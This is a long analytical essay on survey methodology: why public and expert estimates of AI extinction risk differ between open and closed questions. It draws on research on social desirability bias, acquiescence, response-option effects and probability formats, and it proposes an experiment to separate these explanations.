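Self-censorship is a form of social desirability bias, the distortion of answers towards what respondents think will make them look good. It can explain why AI does better on a list than in an open question only if four things are true:

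- some respondents believe that AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction
- they expect this answer to look silly
- they care how it looks even in an anonymous online survey
- seeing AI on a list removes the worry, because the pollster evidently accepts it as an answer.

### How many people would have to hold back

Enough people seem to believe AI could cause extinction that some respondents could be withholding that answer. In the American poll of April 2023, 22% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. But a respondent can be withholding AI only if it is in their top three, because respondents are asked for no more than three answers.

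People who have never formed a view about AI have nothing to withhold either. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, define the bias as the share of people who give an answer minus the share for whom it is true. This assumes that each person has a true answer before the pollster asks. When people hide a view, the size of the bias is:

bias = share who hold the view × share of them who hide it

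Suppose the pick list gives the true figure, and the drop from 17% to 9% occurred only because people hid their view. The bias is then 8 percentage points, and 47% of the people who hold the view hid it, or about 65% after correcting for the number of answers.

Blair and colleagues cite a finding that 30–70% of clinically confirmed drug users under-report their drug use. Embarrassment could explain the whole gap only if people found AI extinction about as hard to mention as their own drug use, which can get someone fired or arrested. That seems unlikely. Embarrassment could still explain a small part of the gap. If one in ten of the 17% held back, the figure for the open question would be about 15%.

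### Whether the answer looks silly

No published survey appears to have measured how embarrassing people find it to name AI as a cause of human extinction, so the evidence on stigma is indirect. A pollster could ask respondents what they would think of someone who gave that answer, or what they expect other people would think.

Some of the evidence comes from people who discuss the risk professionally. In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to tackle global problems through their careers, admitted that it had worried for ten years about "sounding like 'sci fi'" when it discussed existential risks from AI. It wondered whether it could now worry less, since 46% of Americans had told YouGov that they were concerned about AI causing extinction. The embarrassment was evidently real, but a survey respondent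 typing into a web page does not have a reputation to protect, as an organisation that wants to persuade people does.

Few members of the public seem eager to ridicule the idea that AI could cause human extinction. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, only 10 of the 342 who disagreed dismissed the fear as science fiction. Survey respondents may still expect more ridicule than they would get.

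The statement allows a rough test of self-censorship. Senior scientists and executives endorsed it in May 2023, which should have made AI seem a less foolish answer. If embarrassment had been keeping many people quiet, more of them should then have started to name AI. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans an open question, 12% named AI in April 2023 and 15% did a year later. Given the sample sizes, the true change could be anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 8. This is mild evidence against self-censorship, but it also fits poorly with the idea that people only needed a reminder, since the statement was widely reported.

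Answers given where nobody would find the topic odd could help show whether people withhold the risk elsewhere. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an anonymous poll at a public lecture at Harvard University. Before the lecture, the 89 participants put existential risk from AI at 50.5% on average, and 57% of them put it at 40% or higher. These figures are far above anything in a survey of the general public. But people who attend a lecture on AI risk are likely to be worried already, so the high estimates probably have more to do with who came than with how free they felt to speak. The 25 participants from academia did not differ significantly from the other 64. Academics might be expected to guard their reputations more carefully, but they had little reason to do so in an anonymous poll.

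### Embarrassment in an anonymous survey

The main review of sensitive questions is Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan's *Sensitive questions in surveys* (2007), which covers topics such as illegal drugs, abortion and sexual behavior. Tourangeau and Yan found that misreporting is quite common and depends mostly on the situation. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or repercussions from someone else who might find out.

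People are likely to be more honest when there is no interviewer. Qualtrics' *How to Ask Sensitive Survey Questions* describes Tourangeau and Yan's comparison of seven experiments in which some people told an interviewer about their drug use and others filled in a questionnaire alone. People typically admitted to more drug use on the questionnaire. The British respondents also answered alone, on a website, which removed the most obvious source of embarrassment.

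Later work suggests that the bias is usually modest, even when researchers expect it to be large. Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of list experiments, which estimate how many people hold a sensitive view without revealing who does, with direct questions on the same subjects. The biases were typically smaller than 10 percentage points. People exaggerated their support for authoritarian regimes, perhaps because they feared the police. But there was little sign that they hid their prejudices, although many researchers had assumed they would. An 8-point bias for AI would fall within the usual range, but it would be large for a view that only 17% of people hold.

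According to Blair and colleagues, a sensitive question distorts a person's answer only if the person has in mind someone who might judge the answer, thinks this judge can find it out, thinks they know which answer the judge would prefer, and expects negative consequences for giving a different one.

An anonymous survey can meet all of these conditions. Joan knows that a researcher will read what she types, and in the British survey a human coder did check the answers. She may suspect that the researcher will find "robots" funny, and feel briefly embarrassed even though the researcher doesn't know her name. She might also worry that her answer will look like a joke and that she won't be paid, since researchers on Prolific can refuse to pay for careless work. But only £0.30 is at stake, so this is unlikely to trouble many people.

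Respondents can also withhold an answer because they would judge themselves for giving it. Blair and colleagues list self-image among the reasons why people claim to have voted when they haven't. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63%. Joan may think of herself as level-headed and dislike seeing herself type the word "robots".

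This reply explains why Joan might withhold her answer even in an anonymous survey, but it makes it harder to explain why a list would help. If she is embarrassed in front of herself, a list doesn't protect her much either, because she can see herself tick the box. It would help only if it convinced her that level-headed people choose AI too. Self-image is also hard to study, because a list experiment hides answers from the researcher but not from the respondent. The modest biases that Blair and colleagues found therefore don't rule out this kind of embarrassment.

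People can be open about a subject and still hide one thing about it. After Kenya's 2007 election, voters seemed to be honest about whether a politician had given them money, but many apparently hid that the money had influenced their vote. Someone might be willing to say that AI is dangerous but reluctant to say that it will kill everyone. If so, self-censorship would be a bigger problem when pollsters ask what worries people about AI than when they ask about extinction. Respondents to the first question can give a more respectable answer, such as job losses, whereas pollsters who ask about extinction have already raised the embarrassing possibility themselves.

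### What respondents infer from a printed option

The idea that a list makes AI an acceptable answer is based on research into how people read questionnaires. Schwarz and Hippler (1990) argue in *Response alternatives* that respondents treat a survey as a conversation. In conversation, people assume that what the other person says is relevant, so respondents assume that a researcher has a reason for including every option.

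In one experiment, German adults reported how much television they watched each day. Half chose from a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other half from one that ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". Of those given the lower scale, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% of those given the higher scale. The experiment had only 132 respondents, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Respondents apparently took the middle of the scale to be what most people watch, and adjusted their own estimates to it.

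The effect depended on respondents' trust in the researcher. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a social context*, reports that it disappeared when researchers told people that the survey was a trial run to test the options, and when they told students that the scale came from a survey of the elderly. Both results come from unpublished data, but they make sense, because people can't learn anything about themselves from options that don't reflect what is normal for people like them.

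By the same reasoning, a person who sees "robots / artificial intelligence" on YouGov's list can conclude that the pollster expects a fair number of people to choose it. That would reassure someone who was afraid of looking silly. However, the people in the experiment didn't know exactly how much television they watched, so it shows that options influence people's estimates. It only suggests that options can also make people more willing to say what they already believe.

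Seeing AI on one of YouGov's lists doesn't show that serious people worry about it, because the lists have also included an alien invasion. Field records that a British poll of 2,225 adults in January 2025 covered a zombie apocalypse and a religious one as well.

Strange options such as aliens or zombies might still lead more respondents to choose AI, by making it look sensible in comparison. Schwarz and Hippler describe a study in which respondents picked out typically German foods from a list. More of them chose potatoes and noodles when rice came first, because rice seemed much less German.

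A list of answers can also make an embarrassing answer harder to give. Schwarz and Hippler mention a 1977 study in which people markedly under-reported sensitive behavior when the questions were closed. They think this was probably because people learned from the options what was normal. A heavy drinker who finds their true answer at the far end of a scale, for example, can see that the researcher considers it extreme.

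People may also leave out answers that don't embarrass them, because they assume the other person isn't interested. Schwarz points out that if someone asks what you did today, you probably won't mention that you took a shower, but you will tick "took a shower" if it is on a list. Schwarz and Hippler add that respondents are often unsure whether something that comes to mind is the kind of thing the researcher wants to know, a doubt that a list removes.

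Joan might think of AI but decide that the pollster is asking about real disasters, not fictional ones. She would then have considered the answer and withheld it, but this isn't self-censorship, because she isn't protecting her image. This explanation would also work in an anonymous survey, and it doesn't require people to be as ashamed of mentioning AI as they are of admitting drug use. It also fits other topics. In an American survey experiment from the 1970s, people named security as an important feature of a job 13 percent less often when the question was open, and hardly anyone is ashamed of wanting a secure job. Nobody has tested whether the explanation applies to AI, and a failure to recall the answer could produce the same result.

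### Aliens and the judgment of God

Some respondents give odd answers. Rethink Priorities sorted the British answers into categories that included one for aliens and UFOs and another for religious or supernatural causes, such as God's judgment. It based the categories on a pilot of the same question and on the answers themselves, so at least a few people had presumably given such answers. If people are willing to tell a pollster that aliens may wipe out humanity, it seems unlikely that anyone would be too embarrassed to write "AI".

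The text of the report gives no percentages for aliens or divine judgment, and the percentages alone would not settle whether respondents censor themselves, because they would leave out anyone who thought of an answer but withheld it. If 40 respondents thought of aliens and 30 of them kept it to themselves, the survey would record only the 10 who wrote it down. Those 10 may be bolder than most people, or may be joking. A devout person who writes "the judgment of God" probably doesn't find the answer odd, and may be proud of it.

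The rates would be more useful if they could be compared with those from a list. In January 2022, 2% of Britons chose an alien invasion from YouGov's list. If about as many wrote it in unprompted, embarrassment would seem to make little difference, even for a very odd answer. If hardly anyone did, people might be censoring themselves, or they might not think of aliens without a reminder. Roughly 130 people wrote in AI, which shows that some people could give that answer without much discomfort, but others may have thought of it and withheld it.

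### Believing that nobody else is worried

People sometimes hide an opinion that most of those around them share. When many people privately hold a view and each wrongly believes that the others don't, psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller did the classic research in 1993, on drinking at Princeton University. As *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises it, 132 students rated how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus. They rated themselves as less comfortable, which can't be true of students in general. Two further studies, of 242 and 94 students, found the same pattern. Students who felt out of step also felt more alienated and were less inclined to act on their views.

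The same thing happens with climate change. In a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, the economist Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming. On average, respondents thought only 43% of others in their country would.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that how willing a country's people are to support climate action is an important predictor of how willing they think others are. People therefore seem to notice differences in support, even though they underestimate it. If the same is true of AI, worry about extinction should seem more normal to them as it becomes more common.

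In the closest study to AI extinction risk, *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations*, Syropoulos (2025) found that Americans underestimate how much other people care about future generations. Someone who makes this mistake might expect others to find talk of human extinction eccentric. But caring about future generations is a virtue that few people would be embarrassed to claim, whereas believing that machines may kill everyone can seem foolish to others. The study doesn't show that people misjudge each other's views on AI.

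The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how this kind of ignorance can sustain itself. In what she called the spiral of silence, people who believe their opinion is unpopular keep quiet for fear of isolation. Others then hear the opinion less often and conclude it is even rarer than they thought, so more people keep quiet.

The spiral of silence is a theory about what people say in front of others, so it explains why someone never brings up AI at the pub much better than why they don't mention it in an online survey. A respondent filling in a web page doesn't face isolation for their answer. Nobody they know notices if they leave AI out, so their silence doesn't discourage anyone else from mentioning it.

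Even so, silence in conversation can affect survey answers indirectly. If Joan's friends keep their fears about AI to themselves, she seldom hears about them, and AI is less likely to come to mind when a pollster asks about extinction. Stigma would then be part of the reason for the low figure, even though Joan withheld nothing. Finding no self-censorship among respondents would not rule this out.

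### What researchers and advocates hold back

People who work on AI risk have discussed their own self-censorship more openly than anyone else. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, a category that includes more than extinction. The 44 people who replied gave a median answer of 20% for this happening because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted.

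These numbers were higher than most of the estimates that people in the field had published under their own names. In the online discussion, one reader thought that people might be lowering their public estimates to avoid seeming weird. The reader had noticed unintentionally doing something similar in two conversations with people who might be put off by a high probability that transformative AI would arrive soon. Afterwards, the reader's numbers seemed uncharacteristically low. The reader had also felt uneasy about giving high probabilities in an earlier survey, which they remembered as anonymous, but had given their true numbers anyway.

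This is one person's recollection, but it fits the difference between conversations and questionnaires. The reader felt the same discomfort in the survey as in face-to-face conversations, but held back only in the conversations.

Bensinger argued that high estimates are especially awkward because someone who calls a danger likely sounds like a crackpot prophet of doom, while someone who calls it unlikely but worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist. He thought this helped lead many scientists and institutions to understate the risk of COVID in early 2020. The British survey put less of this pressure on people because they only had to list causes, so Joan could put AI third without giving a probability.

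Another reader objected that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower estimates than Bensinger's. If anonymity allowed people to admit to high estimates, those surveys should have produced high estimates too. Bensinger had warned that the bias could instead be upward, because his respondents knew he considered the risk high and some may have raised their answers to suit him. The results also depended on who responded. The few respondents from MIRI gave a median of 70% on the second question, compared with 26% among those who named a different employer.

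The answer options in one of the earlier surveys may have influenced even specialists. Its 75 respondents chose their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from a list of percentages, and their median was 10%. The list had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that this made low answers look normal, much as the scale with low numbers did in the television experiment. But his own survey asked different questions, and five of its respondents said they worked at MIRI, compared with only one in the earlier survey, so it is hard to say how much difference the options made.

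Researchers outside this small field have a different reputation to consider. Karanam, who did most of the coding for University College London's survey of AI researchers, calls scientists who warn of extinction AI "doomers" (the quotation marks are Karanam's). A researcher who doesn't want that label could answer "misinformation" instead. However, the survey asked for only one worry, so the share naming existential risk, which was 3.4%, would be small even if everyone had answered candidly.

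Advocates can also leave out extinction for good reasons unrelated to embarrassment. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages, those about existential risk did worst, so a campaigner who talks about jobs and children instead may be choosing what works. Bensinger suggested that others keep quiet because they fear a panic would make companies race to build AI faster or lead to badly designed laws.

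### Naming AI to make an impression

Social signalling, which means giving or omitting an answer to show what kind of person one is, can add mentions of AI as well as remove them. Joan replaces "robots" with "asteroid" to show that she is sensible. Her nephew, who has read that a Nobel laureate fears extinction by AI, might write "AI" to show that he keeps up with the news, even if he doesn't think it is one of the three most likely causes.

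Others may name AI as a protest. When asked what will destroy humanity, a translator who has lost her job to a chatbot might name AI to complain about it, even if she does not expect it to kill anyone. Someone who loves AI and is tired of gloomy headlines could also protest by leaving it out, despite thinking it dangerous.

The British survey offers little evidence that people named AI, or left it out, to signal something about themselves. If people named AI to seem well informed, we might expect graduates to do so more often, but education made no clear difference. Reform UK voters, who tended to name it most, were probably not repeating a party message, given their party's manifesto. The widening gap between American liberals and conservatives suggests that worry about AI might become a mark of political identity. If it does, some liberals may name AI, and some conservatives may leave it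 out, partly to show which side they are on.

Signalling can both lower and raise the number of people who mention AI, so its effects can cancel out. Suppose that 90 people in 1,000 sincerely consider AI one of the three likeliest causes of extinction. If 30 of them leave it out to seem sensible, and 30 other people add it to seem informed or to protest, 9% of respondents still mention AI, but a third of those who do don't sincerely hold that view.

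## The possibility that closed questions overstate concern

Perhaps hardly anyone who is concerned about AI leaves it out when unprompted. The 9% of Britons who named it in their own words may be close to the true share who are concerned. If so, the 17% who picked it from a list is the figure that needs explaining.

Some people agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. Others form an opinion while reading the question, or pick something from a short list because their own answer isn't on it. These tendencies can inflate measured concern, but they don't affect all closed questions equally.

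### Agreeing with whatever the pollster says

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews how the wording, form and placement of questions change people's answers, including through acquiescence. In a 1970s experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some Americans whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked others whether they agreed with the reverse. About 60% agreed with the first statement and 57% with the second. These add up to 117%, so at least 17% of people would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

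In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans supported the Center for AI Safety's statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". Acquiescence may have raised that figure. If 17% of Americans would also have agreed with the opposite statement, only 42% agreed because of what this one says. But nearly a third of the people in Rethink Priorities' later sample disagreed.

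A newer survey also suggests that Americans don't simply agree with statements about AI. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Jamie E and Moss (2025) had about 2,800 adults rate statements on a scale from -3 to +3. The average rating was 1.2 for the statement that AI poses significant danger but -0.3 for the statement that developers should speed AI up to gain its benefits, whereas people who only wanted to be agreeable would have agreed with both.

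One result looks more like acquiescence. Respondents also tended to agree (1.0 on average) that problems such as biased algorithms deserve attention ahead of more speculative harms, and those who agreed most with this tended to agree that AI poses significant danger, even though the two statements are in tension. Jamie E and Moss suspect that agreement with both reflects a general concern about AI, and their other results support this. Acquiescence should have made the same people more likely to agree with speeding AI up, but they were less likely to.

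Acquiescence can't explain why respondents choose AI more often from YouGov's pick list than they name it in the open survey, because a pick list contains no statement to agree with.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Any closed question can lead people to give an opinion they didn't have, as when Americans took the obscure Monetary Control Bill for a measure against inflation. A "don't know" option helps, but it doesn't reveal how many people have no opinion. Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore’s “What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us”*, points out that the share who choose it depends on how much the pollster encourages or discourages that answer. The 10% of Americans who answered "don't know" to YouGov's list in August 2025 could therefore have been a larger or smaller share if YouGov had offered the option differently.

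Two American surveys from 2025 suggest that many people feel concerned about extinction mainly when a pollster brings it up. When Jamie E and Moss asked people how much they worried about the impact of AI on their lives and on society, 37% answered "only a little bit" and 19% "not at all", which leaves 44% who worried at least a fair amount. In the other survey, 43% told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

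If both figures described an everyday worry, nearly everyone who worried about AI would be worrying about extinction. That is hard to believe, because people who describe their AI worries in their own words rarely mention extinction. Many of YouGov's 43% are probably more like Joan, the invented bus driver, who feels uneasy when the subject comes up and then forgets about it. The comparison is rough, since it takes less to be "somewhat concerned" than to worry a fair amount. It also can't show whether the question created Joan's unease or reminded her of it.

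### Problems that almost nobody volunteers

The best-known evidence that listing an answer can make more people choose it comes from Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott's *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987). Schuman and Scott asked one group of Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country. They asked a second group to choose from four problems, which they had picked because hardly anyone volunteered them, or to name a different one.

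| Most important problem | Open question | Closed question |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of public schools | 1% | 32% |
| Pollution | 1% | 14% |
| Legalized abortion | 0% | 8% |
| Energy shortage | 0% | 6% |
| Any of the four | 2% | 60% |

A pollster using only the closed answers would have concluded that a third of Americans considered the schools the most important national problem. Inviting people to name another problem made surprisingly little difference, because most still chose from the list.

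In a second experiment, Schuman and Scott asked which national or world event or change of the past fifty years was the most important. Fewer than 2% named the invention of the computer in their own words, but about 30% chose it when it appeared on a list. This time the open question is arguably the misleading one, because people who hear "event" think of wars and assassinations, and may leave out the computer even if they would agree that it changed more than any of those events.

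People may pick AI because it is on the list, as with the schools, in which case the open answers are closer to what they think. Or they may consider AI important but not think of it as the kind of answer the pollster wants, as with the computer. We can't tell which from the size of the increase, since both items rose by about 30 percentage points.

Schuman and Scott concluded that neither open nor closed questions reliably show how many people hold a view, or even which view is most common. They thought both formats could still track how opinion changes over time.

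YouGov's list of extinction causes probably influenced answers less than Schuman and Scott's list of national problems, which deliberately excluded the popular answers. YouGov included nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids, which cover the causes that Britons most often volunteer. Someone who would have written "nuclear war" could still choose it instead of settling for AI. The difference between open and closed questions is also much smaller for AI than it was for schools.

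Elsey and Moss noted that the risks also ranked in much the same order in their open survey as in YouGov's, despite the different format. The main exception was that nuclear war and climate change swapped places at the top.

A list of options influences answers more when respondents can't reject it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) criticises a question that described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030 and made experts choose one. Experts who expected something else could not say so. YouGov's respondents, by contrast, could answer "other" or "don't know", and they didn't have to pick more than one cause.

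### When the two formats show different trends

Over the long run, AI has become a more common answer both when YouGov asks Britons to pick from a list and when the Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans an open question.

Between 2023 and 2025, however, the two formats showed different trends among Americans. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race, and in 2025 it found that 43% were. Over the same period, the share who named AI in response to the Observatory's open question doubled.

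The panels differ, so the people who join Prolific may have changed in ways that YouGov's respondents did not. But both trends could be accurate. News coverage may have made the idea come to mind more easily without making more people concerned. The open question would then have measured how easily people think of the idea, while the closed question measured how many are concerned about it.

### The same fear at 27% and at 63%

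The prompted figure for AI varies so much that citing a single number is misleading. All the polls in the table asked Americans closed questions about AI and the end of humanity.

| Poll | What people had to judge | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether extinction by AI is likely | Likely | 27% |
| YouGov, 2025 | How concerned they are about AI ending the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 43% |
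| YouGov, April 2023 | How likely AI is to end the human race | At least somewhat likely | 44% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned they are about AI ending the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Whether reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | Agree | 59% |
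| Politico, September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |

The Yahoo News poll described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) surveyed 1,770 adults. In Jain's poll of registered voters eight months later, about half as large a share thought extinction likely. Belief in the risk probably didn't halve while warnings about AI were becoming more common. Some of the difference may come from polling voters instead of all adults, and some from the looser wording "destroy humanity". The word "somewhat" probably matters too, because people with a mild suspicion can choose an answer that the pollster later counts as belief.

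The word "somewhat" can disappear when people repeat the result. 80,000 Hours described YouGov's 46% as people who were "concerned" or "very concerned", although the milder of the two answers was "somewhat concerned". A reader could easily think the 46% had a definite fear.

Most of the large gap between the 9% of Britons who wrote "AI" and any of these figures does not come from the difference between open and closed questions. Joan could honestly leave AI out of her three causes and also tell YouGov that she is somewhat concerned about it.

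Schuman warns against "survey fundamentalism", the practice of taking the percentages in a poll as a literal picture of public opinion. He is equally critical of "survey cynicism", the belief that polls are worthless because pollsters can get any result they like. In every poll in the table, at least a substantial minority of Americans take the danger seriously when asked about it.

### Percentages and odds

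Question format has its most extreme effect when pollsters ask for a probability. In Rethink Priorities' survey, the median American put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%. This can happen if, for example, 20 people in 100 answer 1% and the rest spread themselves over many other numbers, with half of the 100 answering 15% or more. A news report could therefore truthfully present the public as fairly alarmed, by citing the median, or as hardly worried, by citing the most common answer.

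The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, found that people's answers also depend on how they have to write the number. It ran a tournament in which specialists debated threats to humanity with "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the specialists were more pessimistic, and four months of discussion did little to bring the two groups closer together.

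Alongside the tournament, the FRI asked 912 college graduates for their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. It then asked for their estimates in the form "1 in X".

| Event before 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | How many times lower |
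|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

On the percentage scale, the median graduate put the chance of extinction by AI at about 2%. In the other format, the median estimate was a third of the chance that a given newborn becomes president.

The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either could have caused the drop. Most of the examples the FRI has described were very unlikely events, which may have lowered the estimates. The percentage format also affects answers, because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99 and seldom write 0.00001%. The low figure therefore isn't necessarily closer to what respondents believe. Most of them probably had no number in mind before they were asked and made one up, partly based on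 the format.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers, the lead researcher, Katja Grace, doubts that this affects her results much. She argues that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number should enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, and it would be odd if those were all confused attempts to give a tiny number. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once. If careful thought about small probabilities made people lower their estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower estimates, but theirs are similar or somewhat higher.

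The first of these arguments is the weakest. The FRI's graduates could also have entered 0 or 1 for extinction from any cause. Their median was 5%, yet people from the same sample later gave odds of millions to one. The last argument is stronger. It suggests that researchers who have considered the matter do mean something like the percentages they give, although people who already expected a catastrophe may have thought about it most.

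This mainly undermines the use of the 15% median as evidence of what the public believed before being asked. It doesn't apply directly to the gap between 9% and 17%, because neither British survey asked for a probability.

### The dispute over surveys of AI researchers

Researchers also disagree about whether closed questions overstate concern in surveys of experts. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 took part (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Most questions asked for predictions. An earlier version of the questionnaire, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, acknowledged that many of these questions involved substantial uncertainty and told people to give their "current best guesses".

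Each researcher answered one of three versions of the extinction question. In one, they estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another added "within the next 100 years". In the third, they estimated the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same result.

The median was 5% for the first two versions and 10% for the one about losing control. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The researchers apparently found extinction more plausible when the question described how it might happen, as support theory would predict. The 100-year limit did not change the median. If the public responds the same way, the limit in the British open survey did little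 to lower the figure for AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London think this framing undermines the survey's value. They object that it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, reveals little about how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of seeing risk. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They think answers to an open question better show what researchers care about, and when they asked one, 3.4% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry.

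Grace defends asking for guesses. She writes that people used to claim nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and that even unreliable guesses can show this is false. Governments also have to act on some view of the future when they decide whether to regulate AI, so she thinks it is better to have the guesses of many informed people than those of whoever happens to be advising them.

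She also denies that the survey steered its respondents toward extinction or mainly attracted people who were already worried. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Half of the respondents had to consider everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Only 10.3% said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest. Among people who had thought little or very little about that subject, the median estimate was still 5%.

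The last figure is good evidence that the result didn't come from worried researchers signing up in large numbers. But it also gives the critics some support. Some of these people said they couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject, yet they gave the same median as everyone else. Their 5% looks more like an opinion formed on the spot than a belief they had held for years.

Each side can also criticize the other's sample. O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed responses from only 4.3% of the people they invited. In AI Impacts' survey, 15% of those invited answered at least one question and 14% reached the end. AI Impacts paid its respondents, while O'Donovan and colleagues did not.

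### Why 3% and 10% can both be right

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median answer of 10% to the general extinction question, twice the 2023 figure, and an average of 18.3%. It argues that the 3% from University College London does not refute these numbers, because someone can see a real chance of catastrophe and still worry more about other problems day to day. Similarly, people insure their homes against fire, though few would name it as their biggest worry.

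AI Impacts' own results support this argument. In the same survey, researchers rated how concerning various scenarios were for the next thirty years. Of those who answered, 83% found the spread of false information such as deepfakes substantially or extremely concerning, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. The share of researchers who worry about a catastrophe differs between the closed and open surveys, but misinformation ranks above a rogue AI in both.

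The open survey also included a closed question, which produced a different ranking. When O'Donovan and colleagues showed researchers a list of AI's possible negative effects, using data without consent was among the three they chose most often. When the same researchers described one worry in their own words, only 4.0% of answers concerned privacy and 1.1% the sourcing of training data. Some of this difference arises because the closed question allowed several choices and the open one asked for a single worry. Even so, a common concern can rank far lower when the question is open, so the low position of existential risk in the open answers doesn't prove that researchers don't care about it.

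The argument from priorities doesn't show that the 10% is accurate, or even that researchers would give the same answer to a slightly different question. In the 2024 survey, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about an event that sounds almost identical, the point at which it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date they gave even odds was 2098, 56 years later.

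The median also hides wide disagreement. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th-percentile answer was a 1% chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment, and the 75th-percentile answer was 25%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. This partly answers the complaint that asking for probabilities conceals the variety of opinion, because the full set of answers shows that variety, although news reports that quote only the median conceal it.

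Asking about a long list of risks may also overstate concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, at least one such catastrophe would be about 85% likely. The experts may believe that, especially since a loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic. They may also have found each risk more plausible because they considered it by itself, without checking what their answers implied together.

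The question in Grace's survey covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, and she thinks literal extinction may be only a small part of what researchers had in mind. Some of them mentioned other outcomes in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about problems other than extinction. A headline that gives the median as the chance of human extinction therefore overstates what the researchers said, even if they all answered sincerely.

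Schuman once dealt with a similar conflict over a survey about using animals from pounds in medical research. A medical society wanted the survey, and he agreed to run it only if an opponent of the practice helped write the questions. The two sides agreed on nearly all the wording. For the two questions they couldn't agree on, Schuman gave each version to a random part of the sample. The wording clearly affected answers to one question but made little difference to the other. AI Impacts and O'Donovan's team could write a questionnaire together in the same way, so that neither could blame the other's wording for an unwelcome result.

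## How experiments could separate the explanations

The British surveys that produced the 9% and the 17% differed in more than whether the question was open or closed. Randomly assigning people to one format or the other within a single survey would remove those other differences. Pollsters could then change one feature of the question at a time to find out at which step people stop mentioning AI.

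### Randomly assigning the format

In the basic experiment, a pollster recruits one sample in one week and randomly assigns half of the respondents to an open question asking for the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. The other half get the same question, followed by a list of options. Everyone has to give exactly three answers, and no earlier question mentions AI or extinction. The list should contain the causes that people most often volunteer, plus "other", so that nobody picks AI only because their own answer is missing.

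The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

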